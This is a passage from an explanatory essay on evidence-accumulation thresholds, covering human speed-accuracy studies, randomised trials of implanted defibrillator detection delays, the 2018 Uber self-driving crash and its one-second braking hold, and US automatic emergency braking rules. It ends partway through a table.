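Whether people actually lower their boundaries is harder to establish. A falling boundary makes slow decisions less accurate than fast ones, but so does a fixed boundary if the drift rate varies from trial to trial, because most errors then occur on the difficult trials, which take longer. In 2015 Hawkins and colleagues compared fixed and falling boundaries using data from people and monkeys in three kinds of task. Fixed boundaries fitted better overall, including for much of the human data, but the result depended on the task and on how much practice the participants had.

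People may still be able to lower a boundary when doing so would help. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (2018) calculated the best boundaries for a wide range of experimental conditions and concluded that in many published experiments they may have been almost flat, so even a perfect decision-maker would have appeared to use a fixed boundary. Many experimenters also tell participants only to be "as fast and accurate as possible", which leaves no way to determine the best boundary.

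A recent experiment avoids much of this difficulty by showing the accumulated evidence on screen. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026), three groups of 60 people watched a cartoon pigeon wander towards one of two piles of seed and pressed a key when they thought they knew which pile it would reach. The pigeon's distance from the centre is the accumulated evidence, so its position when they decide shows the decision boundary, after a correction for the time needed to press the key. Each block of trials allowed 600 steps in total, so waiting longer on one trial left fewer steps for the others.

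Participants raised their decision boundaries, meaning they required more evidence before answering, when a wrong answer began to cost four coins. They made no consistent change when the penalty became 30 lost steps instead, where boundary height hardly affected earnings. Within a trial, their boundaries fell only slightly as time passed.

How participants responded to changes in evidence quality depended on whether they could anticipate the changes. When quality differed between blocks, they set higher boundaries for the noisier blocks, as they should to earn more. When it varied randomly from trial to trial, they used about the same boundary for both kinds of trial, although different boundaries would have earned more. In another version, quality changed partway through each trial, and an on-screen timer counted down to the change. Participants tended to move their boundaries in the direction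 that increased their earnings, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse.

### Why error rates are not enough

All these studies rely on response times as well as errors, because quite different decision-makers can have the same error rate. The error rate depends on the drift rate A multiplied by the boundary z, so in the example it stays at 11.9% if one doubles and the other halves. The mean decision time drops from 0.76 to 0.19 seconds if the drift rate doubles and the boundary halves, and rises to 3.05 seconds if the drift rate halves and the boundary doubles. In the slower case the evidence has become much worse, but anyone monitoring only errors would see no change.

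Balci and colleagues' participants got better at the task with practice, although their accuracy showed no significant change over the sessions. Their drift rates rose, meaning that they extracted more information per second from the dots, but their boundaries fell, so the entire benefit of practice was faster responses.

With both measurements, an outsider can separate the two causes. If k is half the natural logarithm of (1 − error rate)/(error rate), then

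A/c = √(k × tanh k / mean decision time)

z/c = √(k × mean decision time / tanh k).

For an error rate of 11.9% and a mean decision time of 0.76 seconds, the formulas give a drift rate and a boundary of 1 each. If the error rate stays the same but the decision time rises to 3.05 seconds, they give a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. The outsider must first subtract T₀, the time not spent deciding, from the measured response time. Otherwise a slow key press or actuator will look like a high boundary. The formulas also assume that the boundaries for the two choices are equal and that the drift rate is the same in every trial.

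Response times alone are ambiguous too. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) analyses a decision-maker who is penalised for each moment of observation and sets the best boundary for each level of difficulty. This decision-maker responds quickly to very easy problems, because the answer soon becomes clear, and to very hard ones, because looking longer would help too little to justify the time. Decisions take longest at intermediate difficulty. A system may therefore speed up because its evidence has improved or because its evidence has become so poor that it stops looking sooner.

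An instruction to hurry may change more than the boundary, which is the amount of evidence people require before deciding. In 2014, Rae and colleagues told people to favour either speed or accuracy while judging brightness. Under the speed instruction, people acted on less evidence, and the evidence they gathered was also of lower quality. The effect appeared with two models of decision-making and again in tasks that involved recognising words and remembering items.

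### From people to machines

The formulas apply to any system that adds up noisy evidence of this kind, but reward rate is often the wrong goal for a machine. It suits a person who can fit in more trials by finishing each one sooner. Faster decisions don't give an earthquake alert system more earthquakes to detect, and a driver doesn't benefit if a car brakes wrongly but is ready for the next hazard sooner. For such systems, the value of speed comes from what happens during the delay, such as the distance a car travels before it brakes.

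The laboratory tasks are also unusually balanced. Both answers are equally likely, both errors usually carry the same penalty, and the participant knows when each trial begins. An alarm has to detect a rare event that may start at any moment, and it stays silent nearly all the time. Its two boundaries should rarely be equally far from the starting point, so an auditor needs to know both the delay and the error rate for each kind of decision.

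People's reasons for waiting too long don't apply to machines either. A machine has an accurate clock, and it avoids errors only as far as its designers penalize them. If it waits too long, the more likely cause is a mistaken estimate of the evidence or a badly set penalty. The advice to err toward a high boundary can also fail, because it depends on the shape of the reward curve. With the three-second deadline above, raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases failures from 13% to 18%.

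People adjust their decision boundaries without being asked, sometimes within 20 trials. A machine keeps the same boundary when the evidence gets worse or the deadline gets shorter, unless its designers gave it a rule for changing it. Its engineers can record the running total of evidence at the moment of decision, the boundary in force, and the separate times spent gathering evidence and carrying out the action, all of which psychologists have to infer when they study people.

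## Implanted defibrillators: a randomised trial of waiting longer

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest with a wire running into the heart. It times every heartbeat and treats rhythms that could kill. The worst is *ventricular fibrillation*, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and the patient soon dies unless a shock restores the rhythm. *Ventricular tachycardia*, a fast beat that starts in the same chambers, is harder to judge because some episodes stop by themselves within seconds and others turn into fibrillation. The device can deliver a burst of rapid pacing, which is painless and often ends a tachycardia, or a high-energy shock.

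The ICD's threshold is a programmed rule, not a learned model. A doctor can change it by altering a few numbers, which has let researchers randomly assign patients different thresholds and compare how many died.

### How the device decides

The device detects tachycardia mainly by heart rate. It measures the interval between beats, which is 300 milliseconds at 200 beats per minute, and compares it with a limit. The specialist societies' joint guidance, *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE expert consensus statement* (Wilkoff, Fauchier and colleagues, 2016), describes the trade-off. A low heart-rate limit catches slower tachycardias but also harmless fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers, while a high one misses some tachycardias.

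The fast rhythm must also last. Many devices count intervals and require, for example, that 30 of the last 40 be shorter than the limit. Thirty intervals take 10 seconds at 180 beats per minute but only 6 seconds at 300, so the wait shortens as the rhythm gets faster. Other devices use a short count followed by a fixed delay. Devices also check whether the fast rhythm began suddenly, whether it is regular, and whether the electrical signal has the shape of a normal beat. Charging for a shock then takes several more seconds.

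This is a crude relative of Wald's sequential test, and it loses information by reducing each interval to "fast" or "slow" before counting.

Missing a dangerous arrhythmia can be fatal. A false alarm may mean a painful shock to someone who is awake, with lasting anxiety and possibly some damage to the heart muscle. Cardiologists call treatment "appropriate" if the rhythm came from the ventricles and "inappropriate" if it didn't. Appropriate treatment may still be unnecessary, because the rhythm might have stopped on its own. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (2026) points out that when a related device, a defibrillator worn outside the body, ends an arrhythmia, this proves that the treatment worked but not that the patient would otherwise have died.

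For about 25 years, doctors and manufacturers favoured treating quickly. Wilkoff and colleagues give two reasons: the first patients had all survived at least one cardiac arrest, and fibrillation becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. Early devices also kept no recordings of the heart's signals, so doctors underestimated how often the devices gave unnecessary shocks. By default, devices began treatment after roughly 2.8 to 5 seconds. Doctors then started implanting ICDs in people who were at risk of a dangerous rhythm but had never had one, which is called *primary prevention*. The base rate of dangerous rhythms among patients fell, and avoidable shocks became a larger share of the total, but devices were still set to treat quickly.

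### The MADIT-RIT trial

The MADIT-RIT trial, reported in 2012, enrolled 1,500 primary-prevention patients with weak hearts and gave each a new defibrillator with one of three settings. The waits below begin after the device detects a fast rhythm, which takes about 2.4 seconds at 200 beats per minute.

| Setting | Patients | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
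| Conventional | 514 | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| High-rate | 500 | record only | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Delayed | 486 | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s |

The main outcome was a patient's first inappropriate treatment, as judged by an independent panel. Average follow-up was 1.4 years. The results here come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*. They include hazard ratios against the conventional setting, where 0.5 means that the event occurred at half the rate.

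| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| First appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Death from any cause | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85), p = 0.01 | 0.56 (0.30–1.02), p = 0.06 |
| Fainting at least once | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

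Both new settings removed at least three quarters of the false alarms, and nearly all of the reduction was in pacing. The first inappropriate treatment was pacing for 17% of the conventional group, compared with 2% and 3% of the other two groups. It was a shock for 4%, 2% and 3% respectively, which did not differ significantly.

The obvious danger of waiting was fainting, since a very fast heartbeat can reduce blood flow to the brain. The trial found no significant increase in fainting, but it was too small to exclude one. The hazard ratios were 1.32 for the high-rate setting and 1.09 for the delayed one, with 95% confidence intervals extending up to 2.47 and 2.05, so either setting might have doubled the risk.

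The percentages for death correspond to 34, 16 and 21 people. On these figures, the high-rate setting prevented one death for about every 30 patients. The high-rate and delayed groups differed by only five deaths, so we can't conclude that only the high-rate setting saved lives, even though its p-value was below 0.05 and the delayed setting's was slightly above.

### Was it the rate or the wait?

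Under the high-rate setting, the device did not treat rhythms below 200 beats per minute, and it waited 1.5 seconds longer before treating faster ones. In *Reassessing the role of antitachycardia pacing in fast ventricular arrhythmias*, Schuger, Daubert and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the wait by looking only at ventricular rhythms of 200 or more, which all three settings treated. Including detection time, treatment began after about 3.4 seconds in the conventional group, 4.9 in the high-rate group and, for rhythms below 250, 14.4 in the delayed group.

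| Ventricular rhythms of 200 or more | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 11.5% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Treated first with pacing | 10.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Needed a shock in the end | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Pacing that appeared to succeed | 76% | 67% | 58% |

Waiting an extra 1.5 seconds more than halved the share of patients who received pacing, but about as many needed a shock. Schuger and colleagues conclude that many of these rhythms were stopping by themselves. The comparison with the delayed group doesn't isolate the effect of waiting as well as they suggest, because that group's devices also checked the type of rhythm at 200 to 249 beats per minute, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)*. The other two groups had no such checks at those rates,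 so comparing them with each other is a better test of waiting alone. The analysis was also retrospective, and only 12 patients in the delayed group received pacing first.

Waiting here improves the evidence about what the heart is doing and also gives the event time to end, a possibility Wald's test doesn't allow for.

The last row of the table is a strong argument for testing thresholds by experiment. An audit of the conventional devices' own recordings would have found correctly identified ventricular rhythms that ended after pacing three times out of four, an excellent record by the usual measures. Only a comparison with similar patients whose devices waited longer could show how many of those rhythms would have ended without pacing.

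Random assignment also avoided the need to state how bad each error is, which the best-threshold formula requires. Deaths from any cause include those caused by unnecessary treatment and those caused by treatment that came too late. But counting deaths leaves out pain and fear, and it can show which setting is better only if the trial is large or the effect is big.

### Why did fewer patients die?

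One explanation for the extra deaths is that shocks damage the heart. The College's review cites evidence that shocks can weaken the heart muscle and worsen heart failure, and shocked patients do die more often. But shock damage is a poor explanation on its own for the deaths in this trial. Counting every occurrence and not just first treatments, the conventional group had 31 cases of inappropriate shock and the high-rate group had 14, while appropriate shocks were about equally common. Practically all of the 17 extra cases would have had to be fatal to account for the 18 extra deaths.

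The review therefore suggests that pacing may be responsible, since the gap there was much wider, with 104 inappropriate cases against 20. An earlier trial that compared pacing with shocks had also found a trend towards more deaths with pacing. But Schuger and colleagues point out that if pacing often caused a more dangerous heart rhythm, the group that received most of the pacing should have needed more shocks, and it didn't.

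Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, examined all 71 deaths and classed 40 as cardiac, 23 as non-cardiac and 8 as unknown. Patients who had received an appropriate shock were about six times as likely to die as those who hadn't, and patients who had received any inappropriate treatment were 2.6 times as likely. Appropriate pacing alone was not associated with extra risk (hazard ratio 1.02), although the interval was wide (0.36 to 2.88). These results don't show that the treatments caused any deaths, because the sickest hearts produce the most dangerous rhythms and so receive the most shocks. After adjustment for the treatments received, patients with the conventional setting still had twice the risk of death of those with the high-rate setting. Something other than the recorded treatments therefore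 seems to explain part of the gap, and with so few deaths it may well be chance.

Later trials support a smaller benefit. ADVANCE III, which Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013) reported in *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, compared detection after 30 of 40 heartbeat intervals with detection after 18 of 24 in 1,902 patients. According to NEJM's *Longer Detection Time Helps Prevent Unnecessary ICD Shocks* (2013), the longer count reduced pacing episodes and shocks from 557 to 346, but deaths did not differ significantly. MDedge reported fainting rates of 3.1 per 100 person-years with the longer count and 1.9 with the shorter one, which also did not differ significantly.

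ADVANCE III may have found no difference in deaths because its two settings were closer together. At 200 beats per minute, their waiting times differed by less than 4 seconds, compared with 11 seconds in MADIT-RIT's delayed comparison. But a third trial, PROVIDE, lengthened the wait at that rate by about as much as ADVANCE III and found fewer deaths among its 1,670 patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.70. Mortality was also lower with the longer count in a subgroup of 545 ADVANCE III patients with single-chamber devices, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017), but this result deserves little weight because the whole trial didn't show it.

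Wilkoff and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis of six studies, including MADIT-RIT, which estimated a 30% reduction in deaths and a 50% reduction in inappropriate shocks, with no increase in fainting. The 30% is probably a better guide to the effect on deaths than MADIT-RIT's 55%. There is less evidence for *secondary prevention*, which means treating patients who have already had a dangerous rhythm. Most of it comes from 477 people in ADVANCE III, among whom the longer count reduced appropriate shocks by 36% and deaths were similar.

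### When the device never fires

The opposite error appeared after doctors adopted the new approach. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten cases from four hospitals in which a properly working ICD failed to treat fibrillation in time. Five patients died of it, four survived long enough to receive an external shock, and the device rescued one after a delay. In nine cases, the fibrillation hadn't met the device's programmed rule for treatment.

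One of these patients was a 66-year-old man whose device had stopped an episode two months earlier. This time it detected the fibrillation and began charging, but it missed some of the small electrical signals that followed large ones, so it measured the rhythm as slower than it was. After five slow intervals, the device classified the heart as recovered and cancelled the shock. The fifth interval lasted 332 milliseconds, longer than the limit of 315 (190 beats per minute) that the doctor had set. With a limit of 333 (180 beats per minute), that interval would not have counted as recovery and the device would have delivered the shock. Paramedics restored his heartbeat 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage.

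The manufacturer's trial had tested a threshold of 180 beats per minute. The 2015 guidance allowed 185 to 200 for primary prevention in every manufacturer's devices, but 200 had been tested only on Boston Scientific's, with waits of less than about 5 seconds. Those devices allow 40% of the intervals in the count to be slow, while Medtronic's allow 25%. In its slower detection zone, Medtronic's design requires consecutive fast intervals, so a single missed beat resets the count to zero. This happened repeatedly while an 87-year-old man was in fibrillation, and he died. The same rate setting therefore produced a different threshold in each manufacturer's device, and a long count increased the difference.

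Eight of the ten devices had been tested at implantation, and all eight had detected fibrillation reliably in those tests.

These failures accounted for 5 of 47 deaths (11%) among ICD patients at the two hospitals that tracked every death. Ten cases can't show that the older settings would have saved more people overall, and Thøgersen and colleagues don't claim this. They note that the trials and related studies reported no deaths from untreated rhythms among 6,414 patients with the newer settings. That result would be surprising if the true risk over the study period were above about 1 in 2,100.

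That reassurance depends on missed arrhythmias being found, but hospitals rarely read an ICD's memory after its owner dies, according to *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review from Barts Heart Centre in London. Barts had checked 849 of its own patients in 2020, found no undetected arrhythmias and kept its settings. It has since found six patients who died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed, but only because their devices' data happened to be downloaded after death. Reports of untreated arrhythmias to the US regulator rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023, but such reports can't show whether the settings were to blame.

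### Who sets the numbers

Boston Scientific made the ICDs in MADIT-RIT and paid for the trial through a grant to the University of Rochester. This funding doesn't obviously bias a comparison between settings of the same product, but it helps explain why each trial tested only one manufacturer's devices. The societies therefore had to extrapolate to other manufacturers' devices. For the 2015 guidance, 35 specialists voted on 32 recommendations, each of which needed more than 80% support.

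Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019) revised the settings in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, acknowledging reports of patients harmed under the earlier ones. The update gives separate values for each manufacturer. For patients with no history of tachycardia, it now lists the 200 limit as an option for Boston Scientific's devices, and 187 or 188 for Abbott, Biotronik and Medtronic. For Medtronic's slower zone, which counts consecutive intervals, it recommends a shorter count of 24, citing data from another trial, PainFree SST. Abbott had by then taken over the company that made the 66-year-old man's device. The 187 recommended for Abbott is still above the tested 180, and on its own would probably not have saved him.

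Stiles and colleagues defend relying on trials over case reports. They argue that patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never know it, while a failure to treat leaves a detailed record. The Barts review suggests that many failures leave no record that anyone reads. Both can be true, in which case complaints alone cannot show how often devices give unnecessary shocks or fail to treat.

The update leaves the final decision to the treating physician, in discussion with the patient, but in practice the manufacturer's default often determines the settings. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (2026), studied 4,021 Italian patients with Boston Scientific devices. Only 0.3% of devices met all the criteria for the high-rate setting before 2020, which was eight years after the trial and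 five after the guidance. The company changed its defaults in June 2020, and by 2023 the share was 15%. The share of devices set only to record rhythms in the slowest zone rose from 18% to 88%. Only 14 of the 4,021 devices had the delayed setting.

Two of the study's authors work for Boston Scientific, and the data didn't identify secondary-prevention patients, for whom a lower limit may be right. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues avoided the second problem in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* (2025) by including only primary-prevention patients with heart failure, with devices from several manufacturers. Of 1,815 devices implanted in Europe between 2018 and 2022, 69% were not programmed according to the guidelines, and about a third allowed treatment at 180 beats per minute or below.

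Doctors also rarely revisit the settings. Between the first check and the last in the Italian data, the number of devices that met all the high-rate criteria rose only from 179 to 183. The delay before a shock can grow even if the settings stay the same, because an ICD takes longer to charge as its battery runs down. When the societies wrote their guidance in 2015, nobody had studied the combined effect of slower charging and a longer wait.

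## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: one second added to avoid false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with a driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The group was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to delay emergency braking by one second. Longer delays helped many defibrillator patients, but at the speed this car was going, it travelled about 19 metres in one second.

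The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. It presented the technical record in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

Radar picked Herzberg up first, when the car was about 107 metres away. After that the system relied mainly on lidar, a laser scanner.

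| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
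| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

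The car lost a little speed because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The one-second hold was a small part of the delay, because the system had already taken 4.4 seconds after the first detection to recognise an emergency.

### How the system lost its evidence

A self-driving car sees the road as a series of frames. As *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* explains, the software has to recognize that an object in one frame is the same object it saw a moment earlier in a slightly different place. Uber's system did this and used the object's past positions to predict where it would go next. But whenever the system changed its classification of the object, it stopped using those positions and treated the object as new.

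The classification also determined the path the system predicted for an object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from observed movement and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

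Her sideways movement was the best evidence of danger, and it was equally informative whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car. Wald's test depends on a running total of evidence. Uber's design repeatedly reset that kind of total, much as a missed beat restarted the count in one of the defibrillators that failed to fire.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had lasted a few tenths of a second, just long enough for the system to use some past positions. The system still predicted travel along the next lane, based on the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow lanes.

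Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept the history and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the company, the new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking with more than 4 seconds left. The sensors had apparently collected enough evidence in time. But the simulation can't show which change produced the improvement, and Uber's engineers already knew what they were looking for.

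### The rule for emergencies

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The system then followed three steps:

1. Hold back the planned braking for one second, a period called *action suppression*, while the system checks the hazard and looks for another path, or the operator takes over. Give the operator no alert.
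2. If the hazard remains and braking within the limits would prevent a collision, brake up to the limits.
3. If braking within the limits would not prevent it, sound an alert and slow down gradually. Do not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

The second step could rarely apply to a real emergency. By definition, the situation already needed more braking than the limits allowed, and another second of approach would increase the braking needed. Unless the hazard moved away or had looked worse than it was, the rule led to the third step, so in practice the design left real emergencies to the operator.

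The one-second delay also did the opposite of what the theory of deadlines recommends, which is usually to require less evidence before acting as time runs out. Uber's system responded immediately to mild conflicts and waited only when it had the least time to spare.

Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, which was reasonable. Its fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and true emergencies are so rare that most alarms would be false. Sudden braking can also cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't record how many of these followed needless braking.

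The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It was more critical of combining that suppression with the third step, which was not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

### What braking could have done

During the one-second suppression, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph and travelled about 18.7 metres (61 feet), leaving roughly 3.5 metres before impact.

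The NTSB found that preventing the collision at that point would have required harder braking than the system allowed, but it did not estimate what immediate hard braking would have achieved. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which is enough, with the recorded speeds, for a rough estimate.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
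|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Same rule, without the one-second hold | A little below 39 mph |
| Immediate braking up to Uber's limits | About 30 mph |
| The same, with the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash | About 22 mph |
| Immediate braking at 0.92 g | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The last row assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. If they took a fifth of a second to respond, the car would have hit her at about 12 mph. The one-second hold probably mattered less than the system's rule against braking hard for a crash it couldn't prevent. With that rule still in place, removing the hold would have changed little.

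Volvo's simulations also suggest that braking late would still have helped. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. In 17 of 20 simulated variations of Herzberg's movement, it avoided the collision because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

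Uber's design switched off Volvo's system whenever Uber's own was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Fortune (2018), describing the agency's preliminary findings, had reported that Uber gave a different reason, which was to reduce "erratic behavior".

### Who chose the delay, and who could have known

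Uber's Advanced Technologies Group chose the one-second delay. Neither of the two NTSB reports gives the false-alarm rate that worried the company, a target for reducing it, or a calculation behind the length of the delay. The group had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

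No outside body had to approve the setting. The federal government did not oversee the testing of self-driving cars. Developers could submit a safety self-assessment, which needed no approval, and Uber submitted one in November 2018, after the crash. Arizona required no application to test a car with an operator inside. The state's oversight committee met only twice, and neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from developers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

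Watching the cars would have revealed little. The delay operated only in emergencies, and its visible effect was the absence of braking.

Public reporting can encourage companies to set the wrong threshold. California requires developers to report how often their systems hand back control. The NTSB cites the criticism that a company can improve this figure by raising the threshold at which its system disengages, which may make the car more dangerous.

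### The operator's part in the threshold

The one-second hold relied on an alert operator to notice the danger without a warning from the car. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the car alerted the operator as the hold began, but in the NTSB timeline the alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

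Her inattention was also foreseeable. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. In autumn 2017, Uber had removed the second operator from each car, which let it run more cars. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In those they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

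The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which the agency attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

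Others put more weight on the technology. Meyer (2018) relayed an early leaked claim that the tuning of the software that decides which objects need a reaction was to blame. IEEE Spectrum described "a cascade of poor design decisions". The human-factors site Visual Expert called the one-second delay "a feature, not a bug" and criticised the agency for leaving the driving system out of its statement of cause.

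Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, took nearly the opposite view in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*. He argued that all prototypes make dangerous mistakes, so the main fault lay in the arrangements for the safety driver, and that Uber's managers were responsible for putting a negligent person in that role alone. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also faulted the company, calling the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

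The case against Uber's management is the strongest, because the threshold was defensible only if someone was watching the road. Uber reduced false alarms by leaving real emergencies to the operator, so the miss rate of the car and operator together depended on how often the operator looked away. On this trip, the operator looked away about a third of the time. Uber could have measured this across its fleet with cameras it already had. But Visual Expert is right that the driving system belonged among the contributing factors. The NTSB itself found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

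### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When testing resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, each car carried two operators and a camera system that sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars, which allowed Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. The driving system now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object.

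Uber shortened the one-second hold in steps, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. The system could now brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and its braking could build up four times as fast.

The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. That is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because the cars now drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where they needed about a third of the stopping distance they had needed at 45 mph, and Uber had made many other changes at the same time. Comparing the false-alarm rates at 45 mph with and without the delay would show how many false alarms it prevented, but nobody has published those rates.

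## Automatic emergency braking: a threshold written into law

*Automatic emergency braking* uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent crash. It applies the brakes if the driver hasn't, and adds force if the driver is braking too gently. About 90% of new American cars had it by 2022, and Volvo's version is the one Uber had switched off in Tempe. Nobody outside Uber had to approve the company's one-second delay, but for ordinary cars, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has written performance requirements into law. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains the standard, usually called FMVSS 127, and responses to its critics.

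The standard is strict about misses and much looser about false alarms, and it leaves the threshold itself to the manufacturer.

### How a car decides to brake

The usual measure of urgency is *time to collision*, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry 40 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. In a simple design, the system warns the driver when the time to collision falls below one value and brakes when it falls below a smaller one. It also needs enough evidence that the object is real and in the car's path.

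A car that brakes at a constant rate a from a closing speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Dividing by v gives the time to collision at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash:

latest time to collision = v / 2a

The table applies this to a stationary obstacle and braking at 0.9 g, close to what police measured on the road in Tempe.

| Speed | Latest time to collision | Distance from the obstacle |
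|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0.63 s | 7 m |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 1.26 s | 28 m |
| 62 mph (100 km/h) | 1.57 s | 44 m |
| 90 mph (145 km/h) | 2.28 s | 92 m |

Brakes also take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the system must decide earlier still.

A car travelling at 90 mph must start braking 13 times as far from an obstacle as one travelling at 25 mph. At that distance the obstacle covers far fewer pixels of the camera image, and a small error in estimating how the road bends can make the system place a parked car in the wrong lane. There is also more time before impact in which the vehicle ahead may turn off or the driver may steer around it. Moving a car 2 metres sideways at half of g takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. Below roughly 35 mph, the system can therefore wait until it is too late to steer around the obstacle. At 50 mph it must brake about a third of a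 second before an attentive driver would need to steer, and if the driver was about to do so, the braking is a false alarm.

Pedestrians present a similar problem at lower speeds. A car doing 45 mph has to start braking at least 1.14 seconds before impact, and in that time a person walks about 1.6 metres. When braking has to start, a person on course to meet the middle of the car is still well outside its path, so the system has to predict that the person will keep walking.

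### What the standard requires

Congress ordered the standard in the 2021 infrastructure law. The version NHTSA issued in May 2024 applies to nearly all new cars, vans and pickups from September 2029.

| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
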